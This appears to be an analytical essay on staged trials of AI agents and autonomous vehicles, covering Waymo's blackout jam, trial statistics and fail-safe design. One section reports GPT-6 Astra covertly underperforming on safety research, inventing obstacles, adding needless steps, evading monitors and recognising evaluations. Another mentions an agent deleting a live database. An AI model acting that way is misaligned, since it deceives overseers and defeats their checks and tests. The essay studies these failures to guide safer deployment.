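Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that operators must file with the federal road safety agency. The human figures come from police reports and traffic estimates for the same counties. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Even without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

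Waymo made these calculations itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers. The results are still strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than the drivers they replace.

The data show one limit to caution. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent and made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures do not show which vehicle was in front, though a car that brakes readily can still be hit from behind. Crash rates also leave out a stopped car that nobody hits, even if it is holding up an ambulance.

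### 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic lights were dark by noon, and Waymo's cars handled them well for several hours. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

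Waymo claimed at a conference with the Commission in January that its figures on stopped cars were confidential, but released them three weeks later. Waymo (2026) told the Commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, counted under a state definition meant to cover cars that need outside help to proceed. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary reasons such as heavy traffic. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, puts the retrievals at 63 or more, but wrongly reports the stops as "over 1500" stalled taxis.

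The city recorded the effects on everyone else. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

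The agency thinks its records undercount the problem because staff had more urgent work than writing reports, but it admits that it can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut. Two details complicate Waymo's explanation. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car near the burning substation soon after 2.20 p.m., well before the surge in requests. The largest number of reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service to new passengers, which did not clear the cars already in the road.

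### When every car asks at once

Stopping is safe for one car because the rest of the city keeps moving. Other drivers go round it, an agent answers promptly, and a crew fetches it if necessary. All of this gets harder as more cars stop.

On a normal day, 70 agents would seem to be plenty. If each of 3,000 cars needs help 1 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, about 30 will need it at any given moment, and hardly ever more than 50. This calculation fails when a single cause affects hundreds of cars at once.

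As an invented example, suppose that all 70 agents are working on one blackout, that each request takes a minute to handle, and that every moving car sends one every five minutes. With 100 cars, the agents receive fewer than 20 requests a minute and answer each one immediately. With 800 cars, up to 160 arrive each minute and the agents can handle only 70. Cars stop faster than agents can release them, until about 450 are standing still and 350 are moving. Each request then takes more than six minutes, including the wait. A fleet can jam in this way even though every car behaves exactly as it did in the trial.

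The real delays probably also caused further delays, because stopped cars add to the traffic that retrieval crews have to get through. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone would have had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

A small trial would not have revealed this problem and might have been falsely reassuring. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller power cuts. A fleet of 100 cars might have handled even a citywide blackout smoothly.

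Smith describes the road conditions that evening as unusual but foreseeable. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote staff. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers handling another emergency spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response. Waymo could have tested its remote staff by simulating requests from every car in a district at once, without putting any cars on the road.

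CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports a different cause: the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing doesn't mention a network failure and attributes the problem to the volume of requests. If the network had failed, extra agents would not have helped.

### Waymo's changes and the state's rules

Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and accepted responsibility for the trouble officials had in reaching it. It now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation. It has also trained more hotline staff for emergencies and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Waymo would not tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. The company argued in its filing that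 the outage raised no safety issue that called for new rules, because its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly.

The alert is the more useful of the two technical changes, because it could prompt Waymo to act an hour earlier. Marking a blackout should work well for blackouts, but it does little about the next problem that affects many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars added to the traffic jams around the city's fireworks, and the mayor took the matter to the state (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). On 18 November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before the storm (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Reducing the fleet in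 advance is a better response than improving each car's reaction to water, because it works for any emergency that Waymo can see coming, though not for one that comes without warning, such as an earthquake.

The DMV adopted new rules in April 2026, and those on emergencies took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can close an area to driverless cars electronically, and Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. These rules would have spared the dispatchers their long waits on hold. But a company that answers promptly may still have no one free to move the car, and a car stuck in a jam can't leave when it is directed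 to.

San Francisco asked for rules that address the cause more directly, requiring companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and to rehearse them with the city. The Commission's proposed ruling of September 2026 covers exemptions, permits and airports, but not the stoppages. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, wants federal rules to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup staff would help in a blackout, though perhaps not in an earthquake that also brought down the mobile network.

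### Office agents that stop and ask

Stopping is generally safer for an office agent than for a driverless taxi, because it does not block a street and an unsent email or unpaid invoice can usually wait until the afternoon. The exceptions are jobs in which waiting does harm, such as renewing a prescription that is about to run out, and jobs the agent leaves half done, such as a transfer in which it has taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another.

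Office staff who answer agents' questions can be overwhelmed too. Suppose a company's agents process 5,000 invoices a day and refer 1 per cent of them to a person. Two clerks can easily handle those 50 questions. Then a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, and the agents refer 2,000 in one morning. At three minutes each, that is 100 hours of work. This can happen on the first day, to clerks who are paying full attention, unlike the fatigue that Brandwine describes at Amazon. Clearing the backlog by approving everything in it would be a harmful mistake, because it would remove the check just when conditions had become unusual.

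Software has an advantage over cars here because one answer can settle many similar questions. A company can build its system to group two thousand questions about the same new layout, ask one person, and apply the answer to the whole batch after checking a few cases. The company can also limit how many agents keep working while questions go unanswered, much as Waymo reduced its fleet before the November storm. Before widening a trial, it can send its clerks a morning's worth of simulated questions and time their answers.

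## How much a small trial can show

A company can find out in a morning whether its clerks can cope with 2,000 questions from its agents. It is much harder to find out whether an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 cases, because a trial of a few hundred cases will probably end without one even if the agent does make them at that rate.

### The rule of three

Let p be the share of cases in which an agent causes a serious failure, and assume that the cases are independent. The chance of getting through one case safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

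(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a trial of n cases produces no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In Utah, each medication group needs 250 filled prescriptions to leave phase one. If none of them has an error, the upper bound is about 1.2 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trial cannot show that.

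| True rate of serious failure | Chance that 250 cases show none | Expected failures in a million cases | Clean cases needed to bound the rate at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.6% | 20,000 | 150 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 100 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 10 | 300,000 |

A trial of 250 cases is more than large enough to find a fault that affects one case in 50. But it has about a 97.5 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects one case in 10,000, which would cause about 100 harms in a million cases. A health service could not accept 100 patients on the wrong blood thinner, though a company could tolerate 100 wrong refunds.

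Showing that the agent's serious failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a serious failure. The company with 40 server failures a day would need just over two years to collect them if its agent handled every server failure, and more than twenty years if it handled a tenth. One serious failure by the agent would raise the requirement to about 47,000 cases. Even an agent with a third of the target rate, or one serious failure in 30,000 cases, would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one in the first 30,000.

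### A limit known from aviation

Engineers ran into this problem when aircraft began to depend on software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

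Butler and Finelli of NASA found a partial exception for slow systems. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing takes about 1.3 years. An office agent is closer to such a system than a flight computer is, because it may handle a few dozen cases a day and its owner can replay thousands overnight. But somebody has to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

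Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from another direction. They asked what someone with no prior opinion of a system should expect after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A clean month therefore supports only even odds of another clean month. If the agent handles ten times as many cases in the second month, the chance falls to one in eleven.

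Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In data Littlewood and Strigini used from tests of a command and control system, total testing had to increase nearly 12 times to make the average time between failures 3.7 times longer. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

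A company's reputation is a weak substitute for testing. If all n of its earlier products were safe, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe agents, the chance for the ninth would be 90 per cent, and even that assumes it is the same kind of product as the first eight.

People have often quoted the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading of their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), writing that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that is practical to collect. By then, cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt was whether a test was realistic and could detect a failure. That doubt is also a large part of the difficulty with AI agents.

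The limit still applies to driverless cars. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the safety of machine-learning components, assumes that mileage alone cannot feasibly prove safety against rare catastrophes. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car kills no more often than the average American driver, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars had not quite driven that far by the end of June 2026, but the company could show much earlier that they injured fewer people, because injuries are far more common than deaths.

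### Earning the next stage

The 275 million miles come from a study cited in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), which proposes asking an easier question. Before widening a trial, an organisation needs to know how likely the next stage is to pass without a mishap, not the failure rate for all time. If that stage goes well, the organisation can justify a longer one.

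In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a degree of belief and adjusts it as evidence arrives. The usual version requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one number, here the probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all, and assumes the worst about everything else.

Say a company is 90 per cent sure that its system has no such fault, and the system then completes 1,000 cases without a mishap. How confident can the company be about the next 5,000? The worst possibility is a fault rare enough to slip through the trial but common enough to appear soon afterwards. With these numbers, that is a fault that strikes about once in 2,700 cases. Now imagine 1,000 systems that all deserve the same 90 per cent belief:

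- 900 have no fault, and all of them pass the trial.
- 100 have the fault, and 69 of those pass by luck.
- Of the 969 that passed, 58 have a mishap in the next 5,000 cases.

Since 58 is 6 per cent of 969, the company can be 94 per cent confident of no mishap. Bishop and colleagues give the same figure for any future period five times as long as the past one. A fault of any other frequency would give higher confidence.

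Most of that confidence was there before the trial. The company began 90 per cent sure and gained four points. A shorter next stage needs much less initial belief:

| Length of the next stage, as a multiple of the clean cases so far | Initial belief needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

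In the last row the trial contributes almost nothing, and the company is relying on what it believed at the start.

The table counts cases, not days, so the time a stage takes depends on the agent's share of the work. If an agent handles 1 per cent of cases for a month without a mishap, a next stage with five times as many cases would take five months at the same share, but a day and a half at 100 per cent. The company could instead raise the share to 5 per cent in the second month, 30 per cent in the third and 100 per cent in the fourth. If its initial belief was 90 per cent, each of those months would have at least a 94 per cent chance of passing without a mishap, and the total risk would never exceed 10 per cent, however long the agent ran.

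Bishop and colleagues calculate the equivalent for a vehicle fleet that grows at a steady rate. With the same fivefold extension, a clean first year justifies about another year and a half, not five years. A sudden jump in production shortens the period further, but they show that introducing the increase in two steps reduces this effect.

One objection is that nobody should be 90 per cent sure that a language-model agent has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues concede the same about cars that use machine learning on public roads. They think such confidence is more plausible for a simple safety monitor, or for a machine with a narrow job in a closed site such as a mine. The nearest equivalent in an office is a limit outside the agent, such as a credential that does not permit deletion. A company might reasonably be 90 per cent sure that such a limit has no flaw, and could then use the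 trial to strengthen that belief.

A variant of the method replaces "no fault" with "a failure rate below some tiny bound". It works only while that rate adds negligible risk, and it leaves open how far to trust the bound. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave the example of an engineer who is 90 per cent sure that a system fails once in ten million missions, but thinks the rate could be one in a hundred if this is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the 10 per cent doubt. Failure-free operation can lower that figure, because a system that failed once in a hundred missions would soon fail in use.

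A single mishap is enough to destroy the confidence the method has built, and the company must then go back to other methods. That is reasonable early on, when a serious failure would be alarming anyway, but even an acceptably safe system will eventually have one if it runs long enough.

### Cases that fail together

The rule of three assumes that each case is an independent test. Suppose a company tries an agent on 250 invoices, 50 from each of five suppliers, and that an agent which can read a supplier's layout always reads it correctly. The trial then has only five independent tests, one for each layout. If all five results are clean, the upper bound on the share of layouts that the agent gets wrong is 45 per cent.

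Bishop and colleagues consider treating mishaps as independent a tolerable approximation when they are rare. This is reasonable for unrelated errors, but not when a single cause affects many cases at once, as when a power cut stopped Waymo's cars across San Francisco.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor does not assume that tests are independent. At first, the results are similar with or without the assumption. As the clean run gets longer, an assessor who assumes independence becomes almost certain that the system is safe. For an assessor who allows for the worst kind of dependence, confidence rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run can also be a sign that the tests keep repeating each other. In practice, this means counting different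 suppliers, customers and days as well as cases.

### Cases the trial never included

A trial is evidence about the kind of work it contained. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one site to predict reliability at the other. Bishop and colleagues describe the standard mistake as testing a car in summer and predicting from that how it will drive in winter. They add that a single test car cannot sample all the regions where a later fleet will operate.

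A trial may leave out cases that an agent will face later, such as the month-end rush, a foreign currency, or attacks that begin only once a product has enough users to be worth attacking. If 2 per cent of later cases are of a type that the trial left out, and the agent fails in one in twenty of those, its overall failure rate will be at least one in a thousand, however many cases it handled correctly in the trial.

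Choosing trial cases at random helps only with fairly common types of case. If foreign invoices make up 1 per cent of the total, a random sample of 250 will include two or three on average, and none 8 per cent of the time. To learn about foreign invoices, the company has to pick a few hundred of them deliberately and report the results separately.

Evidence from one setting can add some confidence in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through the example of a driverless vehicle that moves to a milder area, where 9 per cent of scenarios are adverse instead of 14 per cent. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, the conservative confidence in its safety is 84.4 per cent without any record from the old area, and about 89.9 per cent with 1,000 clean scenarios from it. Further scenarios from the old area add hardly anything. The example also depends on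 having good reason to believe that the new area is easier, whereas a company that tries an agent on its simplest cases and then widens its use is moving to harder ones.

### A new model in the middle of the trial

Collecting 30,000 cases takes so long that the agent will probably change before the end. If the vendor replaces the model every 90 days, the company with 40 server failures a day will see at most 3,600 cases per version. Even if all of them are clean, the bound for each version is about 1 in 1,200.

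Strictly, a trial's failure-free record starts again from zero when the model changes. This cautious view goes back to Littlewood and Strigini, who argued that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failure can show that it hasn't. Murphy (2026), in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, reports similar advice from managers now running AI agents.

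Restarting the count after every failure gives an agent more chances to pass by luck. An agent that fails in 1 per cent of cases has an 8 per cent chance of completing 250 cases without a failure. If its developers attempt a repair and start again after each failed trial, and none of the repairs works, the agent has a 57 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten trials. The company should therefore record the failed trials along with the successful one. Developers also cannot count a case as a test of the repaired agent if they used it to make the repair because, as Lonkar argues, the sample is then no longer fresh.

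If a company can show that a new version is no worse than the old one, it can count some of the old version's record as evidence about the new one, and any error would make the new version look worse than it is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes several methods of this kind, including one for the period just after a change, when there is little new data. All of them depend on the new version being better, or at least probably better. A higher score on most tests does not establish this for a language model, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra shows.

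### Work that was quietly left undone

A clean record can also mean that nobody noticed the failures. If a company's checks detect only a fifth of serious failures, 250 cases with no detected failures give an upper bound of 6 per cent on the serious failure rate, instead of 1.2 per cent.

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, sometimes underperformed on safety research without telling the user. The blogger thezvi quotes the report at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers had seen Astra add unnecessary preliminary steps, abandon working solutions, and report obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

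OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, the code in each pair was technically identical, and only the names, comments and documentation differed. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden checklist when the work was presented as safety research, and 16 per cent when it was presented as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so a company that had tested Sol and then upgraded to Astra would have had no warning from its own records.

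OpenAI then removed the more visible cases to see how much of the six-point gap remained. The gap was 5 points without the open refusals and 4.7 without the runs in which Astra's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 only when OpenAI also removed every run that contained even a brief ethical doubt. A monitor that caught every refusal and every stated decision would therefore have missed the runs that accounted for most of the gap.

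The motive is uncertain. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50 per cent larger, which fits this explanation. Many of the tasks also involved work a cautious model might object to, such as training another model to evade monitoring. But OpenAI could not rule out motives that Astra never wrote down. An open refusal would also have been much less harmful, because the researchers would have known to use something else. The gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. One of the automatic graders used in that stage sometimes scored covert underperformance above both refusal and full effort, though OpenAI has not established that this was the cause.

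### When behaviour depends on the context

An agent like this fails at different rates depending on how someone describes the work, so a trial's result depends on the mix of descriptions it contains. If 95 per cent of the graded items came from capabilities tasks and 5 per cent from safety tasks, Astra would complete 15.7 per cent overall, against 16 per cent with no safety tasks, a difference too small to notice.

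Watching everyday use would not help much either. In OpenAI employees' own work, Astra stated in its reasoning that it would silently withhold help in 0.25 per cent of safety requests and 0.11 per cent of capabilities requests. A trial of 250 safety requests would have a 53 per cent chance of containing no such case. OpenAI says the true rate for safety requests may be higher than 0.25 per cent, because Astra can also underperform without stating a decision to do so.

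The motive helps predict where else the problem will appear. If Astra is overcautious, the problem should appear mostly in tasks that look dangerous, and a company that processes invoices may never see it. If an agent instead works less well wherever it expects nobody to check, a closely watched trial is the least likely place to find the problem.

Some models can tell when they are being watched. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that Astra recognises evaluations, and that the independent evaluator Apollo Research thought this made its own tests of the model much less useful. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. If an agent recognises a trial, thousands of clean cases in it may be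 no evidence of what the agent will do afterwards.

Companies can copy OpenAI's experiment by giving an agent the same job twice and changing only the context, such as the customer's name, the stated purpose or any sign that a person will review the result. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as large as Astra's, they would need roughly 500 graded items in each context, and more if items within a task tend to succeed or fail together. That is far fewer than 30,000, but the test works only if someone has thought of the right context to vary. OpenAI had a clue because one of its researchers had spent days making no progress with Astra on a project about sabotage by AI models, then made rapid progress after switching to another model.

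## When each approach limits harm

A trial of a few hundred cases will probably miss a rare fault, so anyone relying on such a trial has to consider how much harm a missed fault would do. In the seven cases, the harm ranged from tungsten cubes sold too cheaply to an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes.

### The seven cases compared

| Case | What people could undo | How soon someone noticed | Blast radius | Who knew of the hazard beforehand | Who bore the loss | What limited the harm |
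|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop | Prices and discounts, but not past sales | Often at once, because the customers were colleagues | The stock and cash of one small shop | Andon Labs in part, from its simulation | Anthropic | A small budget and no email to outsiders |
| Claude in Chrome | Almost nothing once data has left | Perhaps never | Every account the user is logged in to | Anthropic | Users, if an attack succeeds | Blocked sites, approval for purchases, and test attacks |
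| Narya on Azure | Most repairs, but not interruptions to customers | Within days, by monitoring each server | A capped number of servers per cluster | Microsoft | Cloud customers | A short list of repairs and rate limits |
| Amazon's outages | The faulty changes, but not the lost orders | Not published; the worst outages lasted about 6 and 13 hours | One service across mainland China, and much of the shopping site | Amazon in general terms, but it did not know about the misconfigured role | Amazon and its customers | Mainly repairs afterwards |
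| PocketOS | The deletion, but only with Railway's help | Within minutes | The whole live database | Railway | PocketOS, rental firms and their customers | Copies that Railway still held |
| Doctronic in Utah | A renewal, until the patient takes the medicine | Before release, in phase one | One patient per error, or many if the AI repeats it | The state and Doctronic | Patients, though the state knew of no serious incident after three months | A physician's approval |
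| Waymo in the blackout | Neither crashes nor delays | Waymo suspended the service after nearly an hour | Up to 829 cars | Smith and Wansley, and the city's dispatchers | Other road users and people waiting for help | Cars that stopped safely and mostly drove on by themselves |

The trial's small size was the main protection only in the office shop. In most of the other cases, something else limited the harm, such as a block on banking sites or a spare copy of the data, and it would have worked about as well in a full release. Waymo's years of slow expansion did not prevent the jam during the blackout.

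In five of the seven cases, somebody clearly knew about the hazard beforehand, though often not the person who could have prevented the harm. Railway had documented that deletions made by a program took effect immediately, and San Francisco's dispatchers had already experienced waits on Waymo's hotline. Hazards look more obvious in hindsight, and the cases are not a random sample. Still, the pattern counts against a well-known argument for learning by trial, which assumes that the most serious dangers are often surprises.

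### Wildavsky's argument for resilience

The argument comes from the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) with resilience (coping with harm once it appears and recovering in better shape). A fail-safe design is a form of anticipation, while a safe-to-fail trial depends on resilience.

*Risks in the Modern World*, a summary by the free-market advocacy group CEI, states his premise that many serious risks, perhaps most, are surprises. If so, people who spend heavily to prevent predictable dangers will often prepare for the wrong ones. Savings, spare capacity and skilled staff are useful in almost any emergency.

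Wildavsky also objected to "trial without error", the demand that people prove a new thing harmless before they may try it. Such a rule prevents the small failures people learn from, and it ignores the harm of going without the new thing. If Utah had refused any trial of AI renewals, some patients might have run out of blood pressure pills, and nobody would have recorded that as an AI incident. Wildavsky's own example was jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall.

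He thought anticipation suited dangers that people can predict and know how to deal with, and he agreed that society should sometimes act in advance against large-scale harm. When people cannot predict a danger or do not know how to deal with it, he preferred to rely more on resilience.

Similarly, Helmrich and Chester find that the most common methods for designing infrastructure assume less complexity and uncertainty than climate change involves. Engineers still calculate from past weather, as if experts could solve the problem on paper.

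The office shop supports Wildavsky. Nobody would have thought to write a rule against onion contracts, and trying to list every such mistake in advance would have taken a designer months, which is too much work to protect a fridge of snacks. Narya's experiments support him too, because only tests on live servers showed that restarts didn't work.

### Failures too costly to learn from

People can learn from an error only if they survive it, notice it and have time to change course. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described "tightly coupled" systems, which don't give them that time. Each step triggers the next, there is little slack, and nobody can pause the process to work out what is wrong. Some systems are also complex, with parts that affect each other in ways the operators can't see. Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems with both properties,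 such as nuclear power plants. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait a few days.

Staged trials suit most office work because it is loosely coupled, although a fast agent can tighten the coupling. A person deleting PocketOS's database by hand would probably have had several chances to stop, but the agent deleted it with one command in nine seconds. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions restores some of the time to intervene.

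Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a stronger reply to Wildavsky. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that interactions between parts can cause accidents even when every part works as designed. She starts with the outcomes that must never happen and works back to constraints that rule them out, so the designer does not have to predict every cause. Anyone at PocketOS could have said in advance that no single command should be able to wipe out the bookings and their backups together, even though nobody could have predicted the exact chain of events.

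This greatly weakens the argument from surprise. An organisation can foresee some disasters and guard against them without knowing what might cause them. It can't do this for outcomes that nobody has imagined, like the onion contract, and trials are still the best way to find those.

Leveson also studied a case in which people learned very little from the first failures. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Clark Turner reported in 1993 that the manufacturer had left out the hardware interlocks of an earlier model and relied on software instead. The earlier model had a similar software fault, but its interlocks prevented any overdose, so its good record was no evidence that the software was safe without them. After early reports of injuries, the manufacturer insisted that the machine could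 not have caused them, and hospitals went on using it.

A company would make the same mistake if it removed an approval gate because of a good trial record, since the agent and its approvers produced that record together.

Fail-safe designs can also create new ways to fail. Perrow warned that safety devices do this by adding complexity, and Wildavsky devoted a chapter of his book to whether they make nuclear plants safer at all. Waymo's confirmation requests, for example, made hundreds of otherwise separate cars depend on the same small team. Organisations therefore need to test their fail-safe designs too.

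Zheng and colleagues set out five levels of authority for AI agents in industrial companies. At the middle level, an agent may act only if a person approves the action, people can reverse it, or the company can limit the damage in some other way. They treat a change to stored program code as reversible but a command to a chemical plant as irreversible. They expect most agents to stay at the middle level or below.

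A company with dangerous or expensive machinery can still run trials in its office. Lazzaro (2026) reports in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* that the mining company Freeport-McMoRan had less room for trial and error than software firms. Its biggest success with agents so far is in sales invoices, which staff can usually correct. It used agents on one product line for six months, processing about $500 million in invoices, and now plans to extend them to other lines.

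### A model of unrecovered loss

A simple formula shows how a trial and a fail-safe design reduce harm in different ways. The expected loss that nobody can recover, from the time an agent starts making errors until someone notices, is

L = r × e × t × u × c,

where r is the number of actions per hour, e the error rate, t the hours to detection, u the share of errors that nobody can put right and c the cost of each of those errors. Multiplying the first three gives the number of errors. The table compares two invented agents and shows what each approach does to each factor.

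| Factor | Slow, watched agent | Fast, unwatched agent | What a small trial does | What a fail-safe design does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour (r) | 20 | 2,000 | Lowers it until the agent gets more work | Lowers it permanently, with a rate limit |
| Error rate (e) | 2% | 0.5% | Reveals common errors, which developers can fix | Blocks some foreseen errors, but does not improve the agent's judgement |
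| Hours to detection (t) | 0.5 | 60 | Lowers it while people pay close attention | Cuts it to almost nothing for foreseen faults, with an automatic stop |
| Share not recoverable (u) | 10% | 40% | Measures it, if staff rehearse the rollback | Lowers it, with spare copies and delayed deletion |
| Cost per unrecovered error (c) | $50 | $50 | Lowers it only if the trial uses cheap cases | Lowers it, with spending caps and narrow permissions |
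| **Expected loss (L)** | **$1** | **$12,000** | | |

The fast agent's error rate is a quarter of the slow one's, but its expected loss is 12,000 times as large. If it runs from Friday evening to Monday morning, it makes 600 errors, 240 of which cannot be corrected. Halving its error rate would save $6,000. An hourly check that caught the problem would save about $11,800, so the company would gain more from paying someone to check on the agent than from buying a better model.

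The formula also shows why widening a successful trial can be dangerous. The agent takes more actions, which raises r, and people watch it less closely, which raises t. If r rises a hundredfold and t tenfold, the error rate would have to fall to a thousandth of its old value to keep the loss the same. A company that keeps t low with an automatic alarm, or u low with good backups, can widen the trial with much less risk.

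The factors affect each other. With Railway's 48-hour delay, a customer who notices wrong deletions after 47 hours can recover everything. If the agent deletes volumes at a steady rate and nobody looks for 60 hours, the deletions from the first 12 hours, a fifth of the total, are permanent. Harm may also continue long after someone detects it. Waymo's cars were still in the road after the company suspended the service, so for a driverless fleet t should run until crews have cleared the streets.

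The model is least useful for rare disasters. Suppose that each action by the slow agent also has a one in 100,000 chance of destroying a $2 million database with no backup. The expected loss over half an hour rises from $1 to about $201, and almost all of it comes from an event that a short trial would probably never reveal. A backup or a credential that does not permit deletion would help, but watching the agent would not, because the damage is complete before anyone can react. The expected loss also understates the danger to a company that could not survive losing the database. Jones, Holling and Peterman made a similar argument about systems too large to be allowed to collapse.

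### Jobs and skills after a rollback

A company can restore its old software in an hour, but it may no longer have the people who used to do the work. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

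The bank reversed the decision in August and apologised. It admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the roles, and let the employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another role and leaving. The reversal was fast, but it was a compensating action rather than a full restoration, because the bank could not undo the weeks that 45 people had spent expecting to lose their jobs.

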